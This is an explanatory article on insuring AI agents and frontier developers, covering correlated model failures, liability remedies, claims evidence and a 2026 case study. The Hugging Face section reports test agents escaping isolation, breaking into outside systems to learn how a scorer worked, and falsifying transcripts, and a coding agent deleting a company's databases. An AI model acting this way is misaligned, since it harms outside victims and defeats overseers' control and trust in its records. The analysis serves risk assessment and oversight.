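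In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because the model flattered users and could reinforce their delusions. Refund agents running on such a model might start agreeing with customers who demanded money the shop did not owe them. A cloud outage would stop the agents completely. A popular application can spread a fault just as widely. For example, researchers found a flaw that could have exposed customer data through every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce. Other weaknesses are common to the whole technology, so a new kind of prompt injection might work on every supplier's models. Trout and colleagues also worry about failures that arise when many agents interact, which tests of a single agent would miss.

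Most application developers keep a second model ready from another supplier, according to Trout and colleagues, and each supplier runs several families of models that fail in different ways. A backup helps in an outage, because people notice the outage, but it does little about false answers that nobody has spotted and nothing about an attack that works on both models. Cyber policies also typically pay for an outage only after it has lasted several hours, so insurers have more protection against short outages than against unnoticed errors.

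Suppose an insurer has sold 1,000 policies, each with a $5 million limit and a $50,000 annual premium, which bring in $50 million a year. (The figures are invented.) In an ordinary year it expects five claims for the full limit, costing $25 million. If claims are independent, it will see more than 12 in about one year in 500. But suppose 30 per cent of the policyholders use the same model. If a defect in that model causes full claims from a fifth of them, the insurer owes 60 × $5 million, or $300 million, which is six years of premiums before expenses.

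The expected cost of such a defect may be quite small. At a 2 per cent chance a year, it is $6 million, or $6,000 per policy. The capital needed to cover a bad year costs much more. After spending 35 per cent of premiums on expenses, the insurer has $32.5 million for claims, but in the bad year it would owe $325 million. If investors want a 10 per cent return for supplying the other $292.5 million, that adds about $29,000 per policy, nearly five times the expected cost of the defect.

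Selling more policies does not spread the risk if the new customers use the same model. The insurer could limit the share of its policies that depend on any one supplier, but this is difficult when three companies supply 80 per cent of the market. If it limited each of the three to 10 per cent of its policies, it would have to find the other 70 per cent of its customers in the remaining fifth of the market. Reinsurance moves the problem to a company that may be even more exposed. If 20 insurers held the same portfolio and each paid the first $100 million of its losses, a reinsurer covering the remaining $200 million for each would owe $4 billion.

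An underwriter can at least ask every applicant which model, backup and cloud it uses, and count how many depend on each. The count has to include other lines of insurance, because the same event may produce cyber, professional liability and general liability claims. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) identifies five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across lines. The insurer could also exclude failures of a shared model, but its policyholders would then have no cover for the fault they are least able to prevent.

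### What frontier developers can buy

The companies that build the shared models need far more cover than their customers. In its 2026 registration for a public share offering, Anthropic told investors that its insurance might not be enough for claims arising from misuse of its models, the models' own behaviour or their use in high-risk settings. It also warned, in a passage quoted by the National Law Review, that any single insurer, and potentially the whole industry, may lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic added that it might be unable to buy some AI liability cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

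Companies write these warnings partly to protect themselves from later shareholder lawsuits, so they tend to list every risk. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, makes a similar point about long risk lists in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning is consistent with what people in the insurance market say, but it is not an estimate of what insurers could pay.

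OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025). Another source said the figure was significantly lower, and all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of OpenAI's possible losses from lawsuits. OpenAI may have bought more since then. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement and used its own money for part of it, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports. That settlement was five times OpenAI's reported cover, and the copyright dispute behind it involved no physical injuries.

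Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but he worries about a model failure that produces thousands of claims at once, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth" (Hindustan Times republished the interview). As a seller of AI insurance, he has more reason to describe strong demand than to say that nobody can meet it.

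OpenAI has also discussed setting up a *captive*, an insurer owned by the company it insures. If OpenAI put $1 billion into a captive and then lost $1 billion, its shareholders would still bear the whole loss. A captive does set money aside before a loss, and it may give the company access to reinsurance, but it doesn't bring in an outside inspector with money at stake. Trout would not let developers meet an insurance requirement with a pure captive.

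### When the possible harm exceeds the assets

The largest developers can pay for large losses themselves. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the filing as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It had also agreed to spend about $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years, and could not cancel most of those contracts. If it became insolvent, its victims might have to share its remaining assets with its suppliers.

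Even so, a very large developer can have the same weak incentives as the earlier developer with $20 million in assets. Suppose it has $130 billion in assets and a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. A precaution that costs $300 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm to the public by $500 million a year, but the developer's own expected losses by only $65 million. The developer also wouldn't insure the full $1 trillion, because most of the premium would cover compensation it could never have paid itself.

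This is the standard economic argument about companies that are *judgment-proof*, or too poor to pay what a court might order. It assumes that a developer can lose only its cash. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* cites possible valuations for Anthropic of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. If a catastrophe would wipe out $1.5 trillion of share value, halving a 0.1 per cent risk is worth $750 million a year to the shareholders, so they should want the $300 million precaution after all.

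The argument is therefore stronger for small developers, and for harms that exceed even a large developer's market value. It may still apply to a large developer whose managers think they would lose their lead if they delayed, because the share value then depends on speed as well as safety. Trout adds that founders may be overconfident. He also describes *charity hazard*, in which a company takes less care because it expects the government to rescue it.

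### Six proposed remedies

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could just manage to cover catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger ones, they outline several arrangements that could be layered. The table compares these with a punitive damages proposal by Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of their co-authors.

| Remedy | Who pays for a very large loss | Who monitors the developer | Evidence needed |
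|---|---|---|---|
| Industry mutual | All member developers | The mutual's inspectors | Inspections that can tell members apart |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, up to the value of the bonds | Hardly anyone after the sale | A modelled probability and a trigger that outsiders can verify |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers up to the required limit | Insurers, while a regulator checks that the policy exists | Enough to set the limit and a premium |
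| Punitive damages | The developer | Nobody in advance | An estimate of the disaster that a smaller accident could have become |
| Strict liability channelled to one party | That party and its insurer | Its insurer | Proof of what caused the harm |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers, unless the industry repays them | Private insurers or a public agency | A definition of the covered event and a count of the losses |

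A *mutual* would be owned by the developers it insures. If five developers each paid $200 million a year and promised up to $10 billion more after an accident, the mutual could raise $50 billion on top of its premiums, or $40 billion if the developer that caused the accident went bankrupt. Every member would have a reason to care about the others' safety. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its share filing that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry. But the members also compete with each other, and they may not want a jointly owned company inspecting their unreleased models. Five members would also spread the risk much less than 1,000 would.

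*Catastrophe bonds* bring in money from investors. An insurer might sell $500 million of bonds, hold the money in a trust and pay investors 8 per cent a year on top of ordinary interest. If a named cloud region failed for more than 24 hours, the insurer would keep the $500 million. Otherwise it would return the money when the bonds expired. If such an outage had a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, investors would expect to lose $10 million a year and receive $40 million for taking the risk. An outage is an easy trigger to verify, but it is much harder to write one for a model that has been giving subtly bad advice. Investors also can do nothing to make the model safer.

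**Compulsory insurance** directly addresses the developer's weak incentive to buy cover. Trout wants the largest developers to buy high-limit catastrophe cover, preferably from a specialised mutual. But Congress can require a $10 billion policy without being able to make anyone sell it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is in effect forbidden. Without a mutual or a backstop, the requirement could therefore amount to a ban on frontier models.

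Weil proposes charging developers for a catastrophe before it happens. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance a year of a minor accident and a one in 10,000 chance a year of a $1 trillion catastrophe with the same underlying cause. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million a year, but no court could collect $1 trillion from the developer afterwards. If courts instead added $10 billion in punitive damages to every minor accident, the expected damages would also be $100 million a year, and the developer would have the money to pay them.

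The $10 billion figure depends entirely on the estimated chance of one in 10,000. If the real chance is one in 100,000, the right award is $1 billion, and a court would have to rely on expert testimony to choose between such figures. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, so an accident with $50 million of damages would normally support less than $500 million in punitive damages. Insurers would play little part, because several states, including California, forbid them to pay punitive damages. The proposal is still attractive when an accident does little harm but reveals a serious danger, because ordinary damages would reflect only the harm done.

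*Channelling* makes one party liable for the harm, whoever else contributed to it. Victims then know whom to sue, and only that party needs a very large policy. Trout finds that channelled strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, works best with insurance. For a catastrophe caused by a model, the natural choice is the foundation model developer, but then a product company that had removed the safeguards might pay nothing unless the law let the developer recover money from it. Strict liability need not apply to all AI, and Weil and colleagues would consider easier rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future self-driving cars.

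A *government backstop* pays losses above a certain point. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers abruptly stopped covering terrorism, which held up construction projects and grounded airlines until the government stepped in. Congress then created a temporary federal scheme, which it has repeatedly extended. Each insurer pays a deductible of 20 per cent of its relevant premiums for the previous year, and the government pays 80 per cent of the rest, up to an overall cap. On similar terms, the insurer with the $300 million loss would pay the first $10 million and a fifth of the remaining $290 million, or $68 million altogether, which it might survive. Taxpayers would pay the other $232 million, although the government could recover some of it through a later charge on policyholders.

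Trout and colleagues fear a repeat of 2001. They suggest that an AI disaster that caused about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars if insurers, investors and customers all pulled back. Some people in the industry call the report's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). The lead author's employer sells such insurance, and the larger figure depends on several groups panicking at once. But even if that figure is too high, an insurer could not pay a $10 billion loss.

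### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States has used most of these remedies together for nuclear power. Electric utilities refused to build reactors until somebody limited their losses, and in 1957 the Price-Anderson Act did so. Private insurers provided $60 million of cover for each large reactor and the government promised another $500 million. Congress later replaced the government's share with money from the industry. The present arrangement has three layers:

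1. Each reactor site has a private liability policy. NRC rules have set the amount at $500 million since January 2024.
2. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor share the excess. Since the last inflation adjustment, in 2023, the NRC's maximum has been about $158 million per reactor for each accident, payable at up to about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, this layer is worth roughly $15 billion.
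3. The law caps liability at the total of the first two layers. Beyond that, Congress has promised to consider what further compensation is needed, but has not set any money aside.

After a $10 billion accident, the site's insurers would pay $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors would owe the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor, which they could pay over about four years. A company with 20 reactors would owe $2 billion, even if none of them had failed. After a $20 billion accident, the insurance and the owners' payments would run out at about $15.5 billion, and the victims would have to seek the remaining $4.5 billion from Congress.

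The act also extends the operator's cover to anyone else who may be liable for an accident, such as the maker of a faulty valve. For the most serious accidents, the operator gives up the defence that it was careful, so nobody has to decide what a reasonable operator would have done.

The second layer is the most useful part for AI developers to copy. The owners pay only after an accident, so nobody has to guess its probability to set a premium. But it works because there are many reactors. If only five developers took part, each would have to promise $3 billion to raise the same $15 billion. A company with Anthropic's cash could afford that, but a start-up with a dangerous model could not.

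Nuclear power's record is reassuring about small accidents but provides little evidence about large ones. Three Mile Island, the worst US accident at a commercial reactor, cost the insurers about $71 million, which was well within the first layer of coverage, and no accident has ever reached the second layer.

### Subsidy, capped compensation and missing loss data

Critics of Price-Anderson call its liability cap a subsidy, because operators do not pay for harm above it. The size of such a subsidy for AI would depend on how much developers could have paid without a cap. Suppose a developer with $130 billion has a one in 10,000 chance a year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a new law caps its liability at $15 billion. The expected harm above the cap is $98.5 million a year. But the developer could never have paid more than $130 billion, so the cap relieves it of only about $11.5 million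 a year. The public was already bearing the other $87 million of expected harm. A government could charge developers for its backstop, though it would need to know the probability of such harm to set a fair price.

The cap is harder to defend to a victim. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has come to more than $60 billion, about four times what the first two US layers could raise. If Congress did not act after an accident on that scale, victims would receive roughly a quarter of their losses, though they would get the covered part more quickly and with more certainty. That may be a good bargain when the developer would otherwise be bankrupt, but a poor one when it has another $100 billion available to pay. A law for AI could therefore guarantee a fund without capping what the developer owes beyond it. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that some people in the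 US government and the AI industry oppose any shield, arguing that the threat of liability makes developers manage their risks.

The third difficulty is setting premiums. Nuclear insurers had almost no accidents to learn from in 1957, so they limited their exposure, sent engineers to inspect the plants and later adjusted premiums to what the engineers found. AI insurers could start the same way, but they would know less, because a reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, whereas people can copy a model, connect it to new tools and use it for things its developer never tested. An underwriter might reasonably put the chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, so the premium for a $1 billion policy would have to cover an expected loss of either $1 million or $10,000. Because that range is so wide, the insurer's most important decision is how much it can afford to lose.

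### Capital and inspection before a standard of care

A standard of care makes negligence verdicts easier to predict, which is very useful to the insurer of an AI agent that handles refunds. It helps less with a catastrophe. Suppose a developer with $5 billion causes $50 billion of harm. If the law requires negligence and the developer met the standard, the victims may get nothing. If the developer fell below the standard, they get at most 10% of their losses unless someone has arranged funding for the other $45 billion. Under strict liability, the insurer owes its share whether or not the developer met the standard, so the developer's care benefits the insurer only by reducing accidents.

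The insurer then has good reason to inspect the developer directly. Inspectors could check who is able to copy the model's weights, try to get an agent out of its test network, read recent incident reports and watch staff rehearse a shutdown. They could ask for a repair that week, without waiting for a committee to revise a standard or a judge to find that a reasonable developer would have made it. They could still use a written standard as a starting point. The cost is manageable because there are so few frontier developers. If a resident team cost $10 million a year at each of the invented mutual's five members, the teams would together use 5 per cent of the premiums. Anthropic has already committed to accepting embedded outside evaluators, according to thezvi, but evaluators working for an insurer would have a stronger reason to look for problems.

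Even a well-funded scheme can compensate people only if there are survivors and a working economy. Bloomberg Law accepts that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI causes harm on the scale of a civilisation. Trout and colleagues agree that nobody can insure against human extinction, but hope that insuring smaller disasters with the same causes would help to prevent it. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* concludes that such harm calls for licences, independent tests before release and a legal power to stop a developer. An insurer can cancel a developer's policy, but that would stop a dangerous model only if the law forbade the developer to operate without insurance.

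## Keeping evidence valid and using it after a loss

The refund agent's insurer set the premium using tests of one version of the agent. The maker may change the agent many times before the policy ends, and a claim may arrive a year after that. The maker therefore needs to tell the insurer about changes that make the old tests a poor guide, and to keep records of what the agent did.

### When to notify the insurer or retest

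Most changes have little effect on losses. If the maker had to report every edit to the agent's instructions, the insurer would soon stop reading the reports. The policy should instead list the changes that could make losses more frequent or more expensive, and what the maker must do about each. The list for the refund agent might be as follows, with example deadlines.

| Change | Why it matters | What the policy could require |
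|---|---|---|
| New model version | Every measured error rate may change | Rerun the representative tests before most customers get the new version |
| New tool or permission, such as a higher refund cap | One mistake can cost more | Notice in advance, and an attempt to break the new cap |
| New class of user, such as wholesale buyers | The old test questions no longer match real ones | A test on the new users' conversations |
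| Rise in blocked requests | The agent or an attacker is putting more pressure on a safeguard | Notice within a week, and an investigation |
| Serious near miss | A safeguard failed, and luck or another safeguard prevented the loss | Notice within 72 hours, then a repair and a retest |

Blocked requests can give a warning before anyone loses money. The earlier estimate of at most one severe leak in 50 years assumed that the agent would ask for other customers' records about 20 times a year. At 200 requests a year, the estimate would rise to at most one in five years. Five blocked requests in a month would be a sensible trigger, since at 20 requests a year that would happen by chance only about once in three years.

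The maker can't report a change it doesn't know about, such as a supplier's unannounced update to the model. To catch such changes, it can record the model's version with every answer and run the same short set of questions each night. The deadline for notice should run from the day the maker learned of the change or should have learned of it.

### Annual audits, quarterly tests and usage data

Trout and colleagues want insurers to keep monitoring policyholders after selling the policy. They suggest that insurers partner with cloud companies and model developers, who could report which safeguards a policyholder has switched on and perhaps how often those safeguards block something. The table compares such continuous data with periodic checks, using invented costs for the refund agent.

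| | Annual audit | Quarterly tests | Continuous usage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $15,000 | $600 for each round of 6,000 conversations, plus staff time | Mostly the cost of setting it up |
| Privacy | The auditor can read sensitive records without taking copies | Little risk if the customers are fictional | High risk if the insurer receives conversations, low if it receives only counts |
| What it misses | Changes after the audit | Rare failures, and behaviour that the agent shows only outside tests | Errors that software does not recognise as errors |

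Suppose an update doubles the agent's costly errors, adding 1,000 a year. If the update could come at any time, an annual audit would detect the problem after an average of six months and 500 extra errors. Quarterly tests would detect it after an average of about six weeks and 125 extra errors. If one error in ten leads to a claim and the average claim is $2,000, quarterly testing would save about $75,000. This assumes that both checks always detect the problem, but a single round of 6,000 tests could easily miss a doubling.

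Usage data arrives faster, but it only helps with things software can count. A jump in total refunds might show up the next morning. But someone has to read an answer to spot a false promise, and even at the doubled rate, staff who checked 200 random answers a week would find only about ten costly errors a year.

The best arrangement for the refund agent is probably to send the insurer daily counts of conversations, refunds and blocked requests, and to retest early when the counts are unusual. An annual audit could check that the counts are accurate. The insurer would not need to read conversations until there was a claim, which matters because the shops' customers never agreed to let an insurer read their complaints.

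### From the loss to the next renewal

Suppose the refund agent sends a shop's customer list to a stranger one Saturday. Someone has to stop the leak before anyone can work out who should pay for it.

Cyber insurers run 24-hour hotlines for reporting incidents. When a policyholder calls, the insurer brings in lawyers, investigators and public relations consultants at pre-negotiated prices. Trout and colleagues think AI insurers can copy much of this, but lawyers and consultants cannot isolate a faulty agent or restore a safe version. Insurers will also need engineers who can, a service that Trout and colleagues say is only just emerging.

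A hasty repair can destroy evidence. For example, restoring an earlier version of the agent may overwrite the instructions that caused the leak. It is usually better to disconnect the agent, then copy its logs, settings and memory before repairing it.

Investigators can then reconstruct what the agent read, which tools it used and what it sent. Some of the evidence may be outside the maker's systems. For example, if the agent obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page, the page may have changed before investigators see it, so the agent's software should save a copy of any outside material it reads. Trout and colleagues also want investigators to look for causes in the system's design, in the conditions it met and in the agent's own errors of observation, reasoning or action. A report that says only that the chatbot hallucinated doesn't identify what to fix.

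To separate a model fault from a product fault, investigators should rerun the material with and without the maker's software, many times each because the answers vary. If the model alone leaks the data in 40 of 50 runs and the full product does so in 42, the model is the likelier source. If the model alone leaks it in only one of the 50, the maker's software or instructions probably caused the problem. The supplier may have retired that version of the model by then, so the maker's contract should guarantee investigators access to old versions. Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify this work.

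The adjuster next compares what the maker did with what it had promised. For this claim, the adjuster checks whether the restriction on database access was on, when someone last tested it, and how quickly staff acted on alerts. The insurer needs these answers before it can apply the policy's dates, exclusions and limits and decide whether to pay.

The maker must have these records before the loss:

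- The agent's inputs, outputs, retrieved documents and tool use, with times
- The model version, instructions, permissions and settings in force on each date
- Test results, near misses and repairs
- Alerts, with the names of the people who received them and what they did
- Human approvals and overrides
- Contracts that divide responsibility among the maker, its suppliers and its customers

The maker should keep them for as long as someone could still sue, in a place where the agent can't alter them.

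Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured investigation report before they settle a major claim. They also warn that claims data can take a year or more to reach underwriters. An insurer can shorten this delay by sending technical findings to its underwriters as soon as investigators have them. If a leak happened because an update switched off a restriction, for example, the insurer could ask every similar policyholder to check for the same fault that week and make the check a condition of renewal.

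### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI described its response in a technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, examined what the agents did and why. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. No insurance claim over the intrusion has been documented, so the insurance analysis here is hypothetical.

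The dates below come from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | By this date, agents had reached the internet without permission. Around this time, an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a hacking test, but they advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They shut it down and began repairs |
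| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion, tell Hugging Face and begin containment |

An insurer would first need to know how well OpenAI had isolated the agents. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that could connect to the outside. If OpenAI had written "our test agents have no direct internet access" on an insurance application, the statement would have been true but misleading. The underwriter would have needed a list of everything the agents could reach, even indirectly, and the results of an attempt to escape that isolation.

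The insurer would also have to check whether the policy covered internal tests. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a policy limited to named commercial products might not apply. OpenAI reports a preliminary result that its production software and instructions can make this behaviour more than 100 times rarer. If that holds, it is a reason to charge less to cover the commercial product, but the test ran without those protections.

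Monitoring produced alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but staff let the tests continue or resume. At the time, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. An underwriter should therefore ask who can stop a test, on what evidence, and whether that person is available at night. Containment also depended on knowing where every copy of the model was. OpenAI reported shutting down the model family by 23 July, then found and shut down another version on 29 July.

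Foreseeability would probably be the main dispute in a negligence case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. A claimant would argue that by 5 July OpenAI knew its agents could take over a system they were only supposed to use, and that keeping the tests paused longer would have been a small burden compared with the possible harm. OpenAI could reply that it made repairs before resuming and that the agents then exploited a different, previously unknown flaw. The claimant's argument seems stronger for July than for May, because fewer people knew about the problem in May. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

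An insurer would have to separate what staff knew at the time from what OpenAI learned later from rereading old records. METR's work does not settle this, because the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were outside its scope. Its evidence is therefore more useful for judging the agents' behaviour than OpenAI's care. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse more than 1,000 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where it notes otherwise.

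The agents' motives matter less to a liability insurer than OpenAI's. METR found that agents joined the attack mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Fortune (2026) reported a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder intended. OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended, so that exclusion would probably not apply unless evidence emerged that someone at OpenAI wanted the intrusion. But if a policy excluded deliberate unauthorised access "by or on behalf of" the policyholder, the insurer could argue that the agents were working on OpenAI's behalf.

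Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that cyber policies usually assume an outside intruder. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS's databases in nine seconds, using a valid credential with too many permissions, so there was no attacker to trigger the cover. Hugging Face could plainly say that outsiders had broken in, but OpenAI would have a harder time claiming for damage to its own systems because it had put the agents there itself.

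The number of events is also uncertain. The agents used two models in many separate test runs, and they entered accounts or systems at other organisations as well as Hugging Face. Suppose, as an invented example, that the losses were $12 million at Hugging Face, $2 million at another company and $500,000 at a third. Suppose also that OpenAI's policy had a $1 million deductible and a $10 million limit for each event. The insurer would pay $10 million if the whole episode counted as one event and $11 million if each victim counted as a separate event. If each of the 700 agents counted separately, the insurer would pay nothing, because the average loss per agent, about $21,000, would be below the deductible.

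The count can also decide which year's policy applies. David Halbreich, the policyholders' lawyer, explains in Help Net Security that claims-made policies often treat related claims as a single claim. If Hugging Face claimed in August and another victim claimed after OpenAI renewed its policy, the new policy might not cover the later claim. The old policy might cover it, but only if OpenAI reported the first claim properly and some of the limit remained.

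All of this depends on reliable logs. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately received. An adjuster would have to find out whether the two organisations were describing the same records, and compare the transcripts with network logs that the agents could not access.

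OpenAI also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. As a simple precaution at the next renewal, an insurer could require developers to remove tasks that appear impossible, since agents that can't succeed honestly have more reason to cheat. Better isolation would still be needed, because agents may also misbehave on tasks they could have solved.

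### Whether a safety report could cost directors their cover

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurance could strengthen the voluntary White House Accord. According to Hindustan Times, he said that an insurer could in some circumstances use a safety issue reported internally under the accord to deny cover under a directors and officers policy. The accord, reproduced in thezvi's *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety*, makes a board committee at each company responsible for receiving safety reports and ensuring that the company fixes the problems. Directors who ignored a report might then have to pay for their own defence and any damages, even though the accord imposes no penalties.

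This threat is real but limited under ordinary policy terms. Directors' policies cover claims of mismanagement, including claims that directors failed to act on a report. Their conduct exclusions typically apply to deliberate fraud or crime, often only after a final court decision. A report that reaches the board partway through a policy year would not normally cancel that year's cover.

The risk is greater when the company applies for a policy or renews one. If the insurer asks about known problems that could lead to a claim, and a director who has read the report says there are none, the insurer may have grounds to refuse a later claim. Under the terms Halbreich recommends, committee members who knew about the problem could lose their cover while the other directors kept theirs.

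In that case the insurer would refuse the claim because of the concealment. Many claims-made policies also let a company report a problem to the insurer before anyone sues, so that later claims about it fall under the current policy. A director who passes on a safety report promptly may therefore have better protection than one who keeps quiet. The insurer might still exclude the problem from the next policy, or add a broad AI exclusion like W. R. Berkley's.

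Sacks's idea could still discourage reporting. Suppose employees report 80 per cent of serious faults and the company repairs 80 per cent of those, so it repairs 64 per cent of all serious faults. If fear of losing cover made directors repair 95 per cent of reported faults, but managers discouraged reports and employees reported only 60 per cent, the company would repair just 57 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

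Some employees already see reporting as risky. KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* describes three researchers who said OpenAI had fired them and who wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". This is their side of a dispute and does not concern insurance. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence of the danger, because some staff saw warnings whose importance the responsible leaders did not understand. thezvi says that OpenAI already had a board committee like the one in the accord, and that the committee either was left out or failed to act. If directors could lose their cover for knowing about a problem, they would have another reason to stay uninformed.

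Lawyers at Reed Smith point out that directors' liability also depends on how the board oversees and documents the company's use of AI, so not knowing about a problem would not fully protect them. An insurer could give directors less reason to avoid learning about problems by promising never to refuse a claim merely because someone had reported one in good faith. It could refuse claims only from directors who hid a report from the insurer or punished the person who made it.

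### What a shared incident database should record

Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared incident database from public sources and policyholders' records, using standard categories. The Decoder reports that METR has called on companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. A list of dramatic failures would help engineers, but insurers also need to know how often the systems worked without failing.

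Suppose the database contains 30 data leaks by agents with a filter on outgoing messages and 10 by agents without one. The database also needs to show how many conversations each group handled, because the leak counts alone make the filter look useless. If the agents with the filter handled 300 million conversations and those without it handled 20 million, the rates are 0.1 and 0.5 leaks per million conversations. The filter may justify a discount, though the companies that installed it may also have been more careful in other ways.

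The Hugging Face incident has a similar gap, because the exact number of agents launched in the tests isn't public. METR says there were tens of thousands, so the 700 attackers were probably no more than about 3.5 per cent of them. Even an exact share would not give an accident rate for OpenAI's customers, because the agents influenced one another and ran with reduced safeguards.

Each entry in the database would need to record:

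- The kind of failure, and whether it caused a loss or was a near miss
- The model version, product type, tools and permissions
- Which safeguards were on, and which failed
- How long the company took to detect and contain the failure
- The amount of use over the same period, including use by companies that had no incidents
- The number of victims and any cause shared with other incidents
- The cost, whether anyone claimed, and what the insurer paid
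- The most recent test result before the incident

Linking test results to claims would improve the weakest number in the refund agent's premium, the guess that 10 per cent of costly errors lead to a claim. If similar agents had made 800 costly errors and 40 of those errors had led to claims, the best estimate would be 5 per cent, with a plausible range of about 3.5 to 7 per cent. Using 5 per cent instead of 10 would cut the premium by more than 40 per cent, as calculated earlier. The estimate would be too low if some customers had not yet claimed for recent errors, so the database would also need the date of each error and each claim.
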